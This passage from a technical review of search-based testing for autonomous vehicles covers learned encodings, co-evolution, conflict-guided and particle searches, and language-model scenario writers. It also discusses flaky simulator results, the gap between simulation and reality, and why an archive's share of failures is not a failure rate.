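A surrogate leaves the genome as it is. RILaST, the main tool in Humeniuk and Khomh's study, replaces it with an encoding that a *variational autoencoder* learns from examples. This is a pair of neural networks. The *encoder* turns a genome x into a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of a second list of numbers, the *latent vector*, and the program draws a latent vector z from those distributions. The *decoder* turns z back into a genome. Training maximises

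E[log p(x|z)] − D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the original genome accurately. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution, q(z|x), is from a standard normal distribution, p(z). Subtracting it pushes the latent vectors into one continuous region, so a small step from one vector usually leads to a similar context.

RILaST uses this model in three stages:

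1. A genetic algorithm generates 10,000 difficult tests without any simulation. For the drone, it favours long detours around the obstacles. For a lane-keeping car, it favours roads with sharp bends.
2. The autoencoder trains on these tests.
3. A second genetic algorithm evolves latent vectors. The decoder turns each one into a test, and the simulator determines its fitness.

The drone tests have up to three obstacles and a genome of 19 numbers, and a flight fails if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. The road tests have 17 numbers for the curvature of successive sections, and a drive fails if more than 85% of the car leaves its lane. The weather stays sunny in both. Humeniuk and Khomh ran each method at least ten times, with 200 flights or two hours of driving tests per run.

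In the drone tests, RILaST found about 4.6 times as many failures as an ordinary genetic algorithm and 59% more than AmbieGen. Another tool, TUMB, found a third more failures than RILaST, but RILaST's were 2.35 times as varied. In the road tests, RILaST found three times as many failures as AmbieGen and at least 3.5 times as many as two finalists from a testing competition, with no significant difference in variety.

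Humeniuk and Khomh also trained an autoencoder on random tests, which helps separate the effect of the encoding from that of the difficult examples. The table compares the number of failures found by the best search method in each case, scaled so that the count for the original genome is 1.

| What the search varies | Drone | Lane-keeping car |
|---|---|---|
| Original genome | 1 | 1 |
| Encoding learned from random tests | about 1.0 | 1.7 |
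| Encoding learned from difficult tests | 3.6 | 4.1 |

For the drone, the encoding alone made almost no difference, so nearly all of the improvement depends on the difficult examples. RILaST and AmbieGen use the same knowledge about detours and bends, but RILaST found more failures, which suggests that training on difficult tests is a better way to use this knowledge than filtering.

The latent vectors are also no shorter than the genomes, with 19 and 17 numbers. Humeniuk and Khomh found that the autoencoder could still reproduce the difficult tests accurately with 16 and 14 numbers, but they did not measure how many failures a search would find with these shorter vectors. Encodings can shrink more when many parameters are redundant. They cite earlier work on a simulated robot arm with 1,000 joints, where the search needed only 200 latent numbers.

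RILaST also needs preparation time before it can search. Generating the difficult tests took 4.7 hours for the drone and 0.9 hours for the roads, and training took another nine minutes. For the roads, this preparation took about half as long as one two-hour search. A fair comparison for a single search would give the other tools the extra hour, although RILaST's lead is probably too large for this to reverse the result. Later searches can reuse the encoding.

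The encoding introduces two kinds of error. The decoder sometimes turns a valid test into an invalid one, with overlapping boxes or an impossibly sharp bend, but a quick check before simulation can catch these invalid tests. A bias in the training data is harder to detect. If every training road has sharp bends, the search will rarely produce gentle roads, even if the car also fails on some of them.

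### Splitting the genome between two populations

*Cooperative co-evolution* divides the genome into parts, evolves a separate population for each, and combines members of the populations into complete tests. Each population has a smaller space to search, and one good part can contribute to many tests.

CoCoMEGA, a tool by Yousefizadeh and colleagues, uses this approach to look for violations of rules about how driving should change with conditions, such as "if a pedestrian appears ahead, the car should slow down by at least 20%". One population holds starting scenarios, including the weather, fixed objects, other vehicles and pedestrians, and the other holds lists of changes, such as adding a pedestrian or switching from sun to rain. For each complete test, the tool pairs a scenario with a list of changes and simulates the drive with and without them. If the car drives at 10 metres per second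 in the original scenario and 9.5 after a pedestrian appears, it exceeds the permitted 8 by 1.5. The score is the average excess over the moments when the rule applies.

Each population has seven members. The first generation tests all 49 pairs, which takes as many tests as seven generations of an ordinary genetic algorithm with the same population size. After that, each member is paired with up to three members kept from the other population, the fittest one and two that add the most variety. A member's fitness is its highest score with any partner. If several members are very similar, only the fittest keep their scores, so that copies don't fill the population.

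This works poorly when the danger depends strongly on which scenario is paired with which list of changes. Suppose a junction is dangerous with only one in 20 lists, while a straight road is mildly dangerous with half of them. If each scenario were tested with three random partners, the chance of finding the danger would be 14% for the junction and 88% for the straight road. Selection would usually drop the junction before it was paired with a list that made it dangerous. Testing more partners reduces this risk but requires more simulation.

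Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran CoCoMEGA on InterFuser in the CARLA simulator, with about 200 simulations per run and ten runs per method. At medium thresholds for severity and difference between tests, CoCoMEGA found 3.8 distinct violations per run, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 2.1 for random sampling. Averaged over all thresholds, it found 83% more than the genetic algorithm and 87% more than random sampling. The other two methods did better when the count included mild violations but required them to be very different from one another.

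Much of CoCoMEGA's lead over the ordinary genetic algorithm may come from its measures to preserve variety rather than from splitting the genome. It found 1.83 times as many violations as the genetic algorithm, and 1.91 times as many as it found without those measures. This suggests that without them it would find about as many as the genetic algorithm (1.83 / 1.91 ≈ 0.96), though the calculation is rough because it uses averages. Testing the genetic algorithm with the same measures would settle the question.

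The same group's next tool, CoCoMagic, compares two versions of a driving system to find what an update changed. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the populations again hold scenarios and changes, but a pair scores highly when one version breaks a rule much more severely than the other. Constraints and a selected starting population keep the scenarios realistic. On InterFuser in CARLA, CoCoMagic found "up to 287%" more distinct, high-severity differences than baseline search methods, or nearly four times as many. This is the largest lead reported, so the typical lead is smaller. Because the figure covers differences between versions, it does not show how many failures the tool would find in a single system.

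### Looking for conflicts before collisions

In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to keep a search from repeating one near-collision by first looking for *conflicts*, in which two vehicles reach the same place within a short time of each other. Merging lanes, crossing paths and head-on encounters can all produce conflicts. Because conflicts are more common than collisions, the search gets useful feedback earlier.

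Their genome gives every other vehicle a speed and an action for each second: go straight, change to the left lane or change to the right lane. The search has two stages:

1. A genetic algorithm looks for scenarios with many conflicts. If another vehicle passes through the same place as the car but at a different time, a mutation changes its speed by 1 metre per second all the way to that place, so that the two arrive closer together.
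2. The program takes the scenario with the most conflicts and makes changes aimed at turning them into collisions. It uses closeness to a collision to judge the results.

The coordinated speed change makes a large difference in a long genome. A vehicle that travels 200 metres at 10 metres per second arrives after 20 seconds. Driving at 11 metres per second the whole way saves 1.8 seconds, while driving at that speed for only one second saves 0.1 seconds. It would therefore take about 18 separate mutations to match one coordinated mutation.

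Chen and colleagues tested the method on Apollo. On a straight road, it found up to 12 types of collision in one run, compared with 6 for AV-Fuzzer, the genetic tool it builds on, and 10 for MOSAT, another genetic tool. Without the restriction to straight roads, it found 14 types, compared with 11 for Legend, which uses a language model to turn accident reports into scenarios for a search. Their claim that the method doubles the diversity of existing methods is therefore true for AV-Fuzzer, but it found 20% more types than MOSAT.

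The first stage counts conflicts without regard to their type, so a scenario with six merging conflicts scores higher than one with five conflicts of different types. Only the scenario with the highest count goes on to the second stage. Chen and colleagues argue that more conflicts mean more diversity, but a scenario can score highly without it. The method also can't guide the search towards failures that involve no conflict between vehicles, such as a car leaving an empty road because glare hides the lane markings. A tester looking for such failures would need another intermediate event, such as a drop in the detector's confidence.

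### Particles and language models as guides

Some newer methods replace crossover and mutation altogether. *Stein variational gradient descent* moves a group of candidates, or *particles*, towards danger while pushing them away from each other. In each step, a particle x moves in the direction

φ(x) = (1/n) × Σ [k(xⱼ, x) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇k(xⱼ, x)], summed over all n particles xⱼ

Here p is the predicted danger, and k measures how similar two particles are, equalling 1 when they are identical and falling towards 0 as they move apart. Both gradients are taken with respect to xⱼ. The first term pulls the particle towards higher predicted danger, giving more weight to the gradients at similar particles, and the second pushes it away from its neighbours.

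For example, suppose two particles are at 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale where log p rises with a slope of 4, and their similarity is k = exp(−(distance)²/0.02) ≈ 0.61. The pull on each is (4 + 0.61 × 4)/2 ≈ 3.2 upwards, and the push is about 3.0, downwards on the lower particle and upwards on the upper one. With a step size of 0.01, the lower particle moves only to 0.402, while the upper one moves to 0.562. The group as a whole moves towards danger, but the particles also spread out.

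Liang and colleagues use this method in PtoP, which chooses the starting positions of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. One of CARLA's maps has 372 starting places, so the car and five other vehicles already have about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. PtoP first generates random candidates and picks the one farthest from all earlier starting positions. It then refines this candidate with the particle method, using gradients from its learned hazard model. During the drive, another testing tool controls the other road users, and PtoP feeds the results back into its hazard model.

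Liang and colleagues tested PtoP on Apollo, Autoware and a neural driving system. They report gains over the baselines of up to 27.7% in the rate of safety violations, 9.6% in scenario diversity and 16.8% in map coverage. They argue that genetic algorithms often gather around a few failures in large spaces. But the gains also reflect the new way of choosing random starts and the tool that runs during the drive, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from using particles instead of evolution. The particles also follow the hazard model's gradients, so errors in the model can send the whole group in the wrong direction.

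Language models can propose new tests using what they have learned about traffic from text. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), one model, the Student, writes ten scenarios at a time. It places other vehicles in eight positions around the car under test and gives each a series of positions and speeds. A more capable model, the Teacher, gives the Student a new strategy only when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving. A program checks the format and limits of every answer before the simulation.

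The genetic baseline, PAFOT, uses the same grid of positions, so the comparison with evolution is fairly direct. The figures are averages over two experimental setups in CARLA.

| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that end in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| Mean time to collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 |

The language models produced collisions in a larger share of scenarios, but the genetic algorithm found more collisions per simulated hour. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the tester can run only a limited number of scenarios or a limited amount of simulated driving. The genetic algorithm's results also varied more between runs.

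Collisions were also so common in this experiment that it provides little evidence about finding rare failures. Ghazal and colleagues classed a collision as avoidable if, during the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough distance to stop. By this rule, they estimated that 60% of the Teach-to-Crash collisions were avoidable on average, with 40% in one setup and 80% in the other. They chose the thresholds themselves, so the rule gives only a rough idea of which collisions reveal faults in the driving system.

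Teach-to-Crash reports 404 distinct groups of failures per run. A run has at most 450 scenarios, and a 90.8% collision rate would give about 409 collisions, so nearly every collision seems to count as its own group. The scenarios differ in detail, but a developer might trace many of them to the same fault. Ghazal and colleagues also did not compare their pair of models with a single, more capable model doing the whole task, so the benefit of dividing the work is uncertain.

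### Choosing a remedy

A tester can combine several of these methods, as PtoP does with a surrogate and particles. The table lists the problem each method addresses and the conditions it needs to help.

| Remedy | Limit it eases | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter screening | Long genomes, in which many mutations change nothing important | Parameters that look weak in a few random contexts don't matter in rare combinations |
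| Surrogate model | Too few simulated runs | A few hundred runs are enough to predict which other contexts are dangerous |
| Learned encoding | Most genomes describe easy tests | Undiscovered failures resemble the training examples |
| Cooperative co-evolution | Too many combinations for a single population | Each part shows its danger with at least one of the few partners it meets |
| Staged search | No useful score until a failure is close | An easily measured event usually comes before the failure |
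| Particle method | Populations that gather around one failure | The hazard model's gradients point towards real failures |
| Language-model writer | Searches that stall, and mutations that a tester has to design by hand | The model can propose the kinds of failure that matter for this system |

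## Checking the contexts found and using them

The search produces an archive of contexts in which the simulated system appeared to fail. Some of these failures are simulator artifacts, some come from scenes that no vehicle could handle, and many are repeats. Checks on a computer take far less effort than track tests, so it makes sense to do them first and then test a real vehicle only in the contexts that pass.

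### Rerunning each failure

A simulated drive can end differently on a second run even if the tester has changed nothing. Engineers call such a test *flaky*. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran one neural driving system ten times on each of 128 short routes in CARLA. On 40 of the routes (31.3%), the number of safety violations differed between runs. On one of these routes, the car met another vehicle at a four-way stop. In some runs the car passed safely, in some it collided, and in some neither vehicle could move.

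They suspect that tiny differences in position grow until the cars behave quite differently. The differences can arise because the simulator carries out its tasks in a varying order, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, or because some code follows the computer's clock instead of simulated time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* lists similar causes for a small rover, and adds the varying speed of its neural network and delays in messages between its programs.<br>

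In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, all 200 scenarios gave the same result every time. But Osikowicz and colleagues used a different driving system in MetaDrive than in CARLA, and their version of CARLA was old, so testers need to measure flakiness in their own setup. The researchers recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment. At five minutes per run, these preliminary runs take 25 hours.

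The randomness can also come from the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives the example of software that assigns lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but the software uses a genetic algorithm.

How often verdicts change depends heavily on the setup. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each in five combinations of simulator and driving system. For the most affected safety requirement in each combination, between 1% and 74% of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others. The 1% came from lane keeping on an empty road.

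They also watched videos of 40 flaky tests. In one test, the streets vanished beneath the car, a simulation fault. In 11, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. In the other 28, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as a near miss in one run and a collision in another. A tester who discards every flaky failure would therefore lose many that deserve investigation.

Rerunning tests also changes the number of failures. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests in the BeamNG simulator, and 240 broke the lane-keeping rule when each test was run once. When they ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, 669 did. Their figures for CARLA's built-in driver are harder to accept. The count rose from 203 to 611, but the verdict changed between runs in only 60 of 1,000 tests. Reruns can add a failure only where the verdict changes, so those 60 tests can't account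 for 408 extra failures.

Evolutionary search makes random failures a bigger problem because it selects for bad results. If 1,000 harmless contexts each have a 2% chance of a random crash, about 20 will crash, and the search will keep those and breed from them. The tester should run each archived failure perhaps ten more times and leave the original run out of the count, since that run is the reason the context is in the archive. A context that fails in seven of the ten new runs is a reliable finding. One that fails in none could still have a failure probability of up to about 26%, because a context with that probability passes ten runs in a row 5% of the time.

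Another remedy is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search for contexts with bad and similar scores in two simulators. This removes many false failures caused by a single simulator, but it also removes real failures that only one of them can reproduce, and it keeps false failures caused by errors that both share.

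Rerunning the detector on an altered photograph usually adds little, because a detector with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image. Applying the raindrop to photographs that the search did not use is more useful.

### Could the system have avoided it?

A repeatable failure may still come from an impossible or unfair scene. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes two errors that a valid test must avoid. *False rejection* means failing a vehicle for a situation outside its physical abilities, such as another car cutting in too close for any brakes to prevent a crash. *False acceptance* means passing a vehicle on a test that demands too little. For example, driving through a green light without having to change speed doesn't show whether the car would have noticed a red one.

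A simple calculation catches many unfair braking tests. A car travelling at v metres per second with a reaction time of r seconds and a deceleration of a needs

stopping distance = v × r + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, braking can't prevent the collision, but at 30 metres it can. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 35.6 metres, so braking can't prevent the collision at 30 metres either. The tester should still check whether the car was driving too fast for the rain, because a collision that is unavoidable in the last two seconds may have been avoidable ten seconds earlier.

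An autopilot that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard test means it also passes easier ones, and *determinate* if, after completing a manoeuvre, it can also complete it when started from any point along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots tested lacked these properties. A car that stops for a pedestrian at 30 metres may therefore hit one at 40, so testers have to include milder contexts rather than assume they are safe.

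The realism of a scene is harder to calculate. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at one carmaker assessed 17 research papers on testing driving systems. They doubted that changes to individual pixels resemble anything a camera records. They took a paper about adversarial patterns on a pedestrian's clothes more seriously, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss people.

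After these checks, the tester can group the remaining failures by which objects the system missed or how the vehicle moved, and then by cause, removing one condition at a time to find it. Grouping by cause matters because one faulty braking rule can lead to several kinds of crash. Developers then need only a few examples from each group.

### Repeating the search

Rerunning a context shows whether the failure is repeatable, but not whether another search would have found it. To learn that, the tester has to repeat the whole search from other random seeds. If a kind of failure appears in only one of ten searches, there are probably other kinds that none of the ten found.

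Repeated searches also allow a fair comparison of methods. A common measure is the Vargha–Delaney effect size, the chance that a random run of method A beats a random run of method B, counting ties as half:

Â₁₂ = P(A > B) + ½ P(A = B)

A value of 0.5 means that neither method tends to do better. Adding more runs does not by itself move the value further from 0.5, whereas it can lower a p-value.

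Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, compare ways of finding patches of noise that make a camera-guided rover leave its track. Their guided search places the patches mostly in parts of the image that strongly influence steering. They repeated each search 30 times. A median of 70.0% of the patterns archived by the guided search made the simulated rover fail, compared with 53.85% for an unguided search, and the guided search did better in about 78% of pairings between the two.

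They replayed each archive twice in simulation, and their p-values match a test that treats the resulting 60 scores per method as independent. This is a common mistake, because two replays of one archive come from the same search. For the benefit of steering guidance alone, they report p < 0.001 with an effect size of 0.32 (the guided search did better in about 68% of pairings). With 30 searches per method and the same effect size, p would be about 0.02, above their threshold of 0.0083 for multiple comparisons. The advantage over the unguided search remains significant.

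### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Repeatable results can still be wrong, because a simulator may make the same mistake every time. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, therefore distinguish flakiness from the reality gap. The gap can cause *false alarms*, which are failures that don't happen in the real world, or *false confidence*, when the simulator misses failures that do. Of the 235 studies of the gap they reviewed, only 61 reported more than one family of measures, such as how well the sensor data match and whether the vehicle behaves the same way, even though images can look realistic without producing the same test verdict.

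Sohail and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They took 60 noise patterns from their searches, 30 that had made the simulated rover leave its track and 30 that had not, and ran each once on the physical rover. They compared each physical result with two simulated runs, for a total of 120 comparisons.

| Result in simulation | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
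| Stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons (95%) where the simulator showed a failure, and in 28 of the 59 (47%) where the simulator showed a safe run. Simulated failures were therefore usually real, but a safe simulated run was poor evidence that the real rover would be safe.

The simulator caught 67% of the real failures (58 of 86), but this figure depends on the even split between simulated failures and passes. In the archives, about 70% of the patterns failed in simulation. With that mix and the same error rates, the simulator would have caught about 82% of the real failures. Each physical result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the disagreements between simulation and reality. The experiment used noise patches rather than weather, so it doesn't validate any model of rain.

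Tests with a full-size car gave a more mixed result. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports eight track runs of two tests that had failed in simulation. Five were unsafe, including one that ended in a collision. Of the runs that simulation had classed as safe or marginally safe, 93.3% were safe on the track. The distances matched less well. In one test the car came within 1.94 metres of an obstacle, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation, and in another the smallest distance varied from 3 to 14 metres between track runs. This simulator is therefore not accurate enough for a search to rank contexts by differences of half a metre.

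Some measurements transfer between simulation and reality better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a real and a simulated vehicle making a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. The shape of the path transferred directly. Rates of rotation matched only after correction for speed, because the real car peaked at 5.6 metres per second and the simulated one at 12.8. The simulated body hardly rolled despite sharp sideways forces, probably because its suspension was too stiff, so a search that rewarded body roll would have been optimising a quantity the simulator got wrong.

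The physical test can be simple for raindrops. Langford's dissertation shows the same view through a clean lens, with real drops on the lens, and with synthetic drops. A tester can run the detector on such pictures and count how often it gives the same answer for real and synthetic drops. The sample should include drops that the search found harmless. Without them, the test can reveal false alarms but not cases where a synthetic drop is harmless and the real one causes a failure.

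Engineers' judgement is a useful check before physical tests. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers found that failures from an evolutionary search matched those they had seen on real robots, but they still recommended repeating the tests in the real world.

### A share of failures is not a failure rate

Suppose an archive holds 50 contexts and the car fails in 30 of them. We can infer almost nothing from this 60% share about how often the car will fail on the road.

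| Conditions | Share of rainy drives | Chance of failure per drive | Contexts in the archive | Failures in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 95% | 0.01% | 5 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 4.9% | 1% | 15 | 5 |
| Heavy rain and low sun | 0.1% | 50% | 30 | 25 |

The failure rate weights each chance of failure by how often the conditions occur:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.049 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0011

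The car fails in about 0.11% of rainy drives, or one in 920. A better search might raise the share of failures in the archive to 100%, but the car's failure rate in rain would still be about 0.11%.

The second column of the table is an *operational profile*, a description of how often each situation occurs in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes models of the probability of failure per scenario and of the risk that remains after testing. The tester needs random samples within each kind of condition to estimate the third column. Contexts from the archive can't serve as these samples, because the search selected them for their results.

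*Subset simulation* estimates rare probabilities while concentrating on dangerous contexts. Suppose that in 10% of realistic drives the gap to another vehicle falls below 10 metres, that in 10% of those it falls below 5 metres, and that 10% of those end in a collision. The collision probability is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. At each stage, the program makes small random changes to the drives that met the threshold, and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that preserves the realistic proportions. Evolutionary selection also moves towards danger in stages, but it doesn't preserve those proportions, so multiplying its success rates wouldn't give the collision probability.

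An archive without failures doesn't show that none exist. A search that concentrated on fog, for example, may never have tried a low sun. Testing another 500 random contexts without a failure puts an upper limit of about 0.6% on the share of the context space where the system fails. That share is measured over the ranges the tester chose, not over real driving, so a car that spends every winter afternoon in that 0.6% may still fail often. The limit also applies only to the simulator, and the real rover failed in nearly half the comparisons where the simulated one was safe.

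### What companies use

The practitioners who assessed papers for Song and colleagues already used subset simulation and the kind of random sampling it relies on. They found several evolutionary tools promising, including CoCoMagic, which could help them compare successive versions of a driving system. But many of their scenarios were recordings they couldn't freely alter, and they asked how search methods would cope with the many parameters even a simple scene needs. They also wanted a common framework for comparing the tools. These were first impressions from workshops at one company, which had not tried the tools for the review.

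Of the 17 papers assessed, 16 were about generating critical scenarios, and only one addressed how to argue that testing is complete. Yet the practitioners had rated completeness joint first among 12 open questions, and the company needs to know when it can stop looking for failures.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. Eight described gradually replacing simulated parts with real ones, first running the software in simulation, then adding the vehicle's computer, and finally using a whole vehicle. Their companies decide when to stop testing by combining requirements, coverage, mileage and engineering judgement, and the interviews revealed no universal threshold. One tester described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are difficult to reproduce under identical conditions, and nobody offered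 a general solution. The researchers already knew seven of the nine experts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

### Retraining a detector

The most direct use of harmful contexts is to train on them. Langford added the raindrops and other effects that Enki had found to training pictures, retrained the networks, and compared them with networks retrained on random contexts. The measure of robustness was the inverse of the worst divergence from normal behaviour:

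robustness = 1 / max over g of D(g)

Here D(g) measures how far the network's behaviour in context g departs from its behaviour on unaltered pictures. For example, if the worst raindrop lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, robustness is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. If retraining halves that drop, robustness doubles to 5.

The formula uses only the worst context, so the result depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for it. Trying more contexts can lower the measured robustness but never raise it. Two networks are comparable only if the tester uses the same contexts for both or searches equally thoroughly for each one's worst context. The measure is also sensitive to unfair contexts such as black pictures, because retraining cannot improve the worst case if it is one of those.

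By this measure, networks retrained on Enki's contexts gained more than those retrained on random ones. The evidence for street photographs is thin, however, because the published t-values imply only two to five trials for each KITTI comparison. With two trials, t must exceed 12.7 to reach the usual 5% significance level, compared with 2.8 for five. A few trials on one network can show that the method is promising but can't reliably measure the gain.

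### Measuring the gain on new contexts

A network retrained on 50 raindrops may do well on those 50 without handling rain better in general. The invented results below show the share of objects a detector finds before and after such retraining.

| Test contexts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No raindrop | 88% | 87% |
| The 50 raindrops used in retraining | 55% | 80% |
| New random raindrops | 82% | 84% |
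| Worst raindrops from a new search against each version | 55% | 60% |

In the second row, the gain appears to be 25 percentage points, but on new raindrops it is between 2 and 5. The last row needs a new search because the old one was run on the old network. Retraining may have moved the weaknesses, for instance from large central drops to small ones near the edge, and the old archive would not show this.

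The tester has to use different contexts for training and testing, not just different photographs. If the same raindrop appears on one set of pictures in training and another in testing, the network has already trained on that drop. Using two drops whose positions differ by 1% of the image width is almost as bad. It is safer to hold back a whole region from training, such as all drops in one corner of the image, or to test on photographs of real rain. The comparison network should also get the same number of extra training pictures, because extra training can help whatever the pictures show.

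### Tuning a throttle controller

Evo-Enki, another tool from Langford's dissertation, applies the same idea to conventional control software. It searches for input signals that a vehicle's throttle controller follows badly, then tunes the controller to follow them better. Before tuning, the controller's mean squared error was 2.43 on the signals from the search and 1.05 on random signals.

The error was 2.67 after the first tuning, 2.25 after the second and 2.15 after the third. The first value is 10% higher than the starting error, and the last is 12% lower. These results come from a single run, so another run might not end with a lower error than it started with.

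Alternating between search and tuning also makes progress hard to measure. If the search produces new signals after each tuning, the error can rise either because the controller got worse or because the signals got harder. The tester can separate the two by saving every version of the controller and running each one on every set of signals. These sets should include random signals never used in tuning, to check that the controller hasn't become worse at ordinary driving.

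### Predicting failures in operation

Retraining can't remove every weakness, so Langford used Enlil's contexts to train the second network, which predicts when the detector will fail. A car could then slow down or rely more on other sensors when its camera is unreliable. Langford compared this predictor's accuracy with that of one trained on random contexts.

Accuracy in such a comparison depends strongly on the mix of test contexts. Detection succeeded in 50 of 59 cases with random lens flares on the Waymo photographs, so a predictor that always predicts "success" would be right 85% of the time. On a test set split equally among Enlil's three categories, it would be right only 33% of the time. A balanced test set also favours a predictor trained on a balanced archive. It would be fairer to report accuracy separately for each category, using contexts that neither training method supplied.

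The mix of harmful and harmless flares matters again once the predictor is in a car. One random flare in 59 caused the detector to miss objects of all kinds. Suppose the predictor recognises 90% of those cases and gives a false warning in 5% of the others. For 59,000 random flares, it would give 900 correct warnings and 2,900 false ones, so only about 24% of its warnings would be correct. Random flares also don't represent real driving conditions, so developers would have to set the warning threshold using recordings from the road. Harmful flares may be even rarer there, which would reduce the share of correct warnings further.
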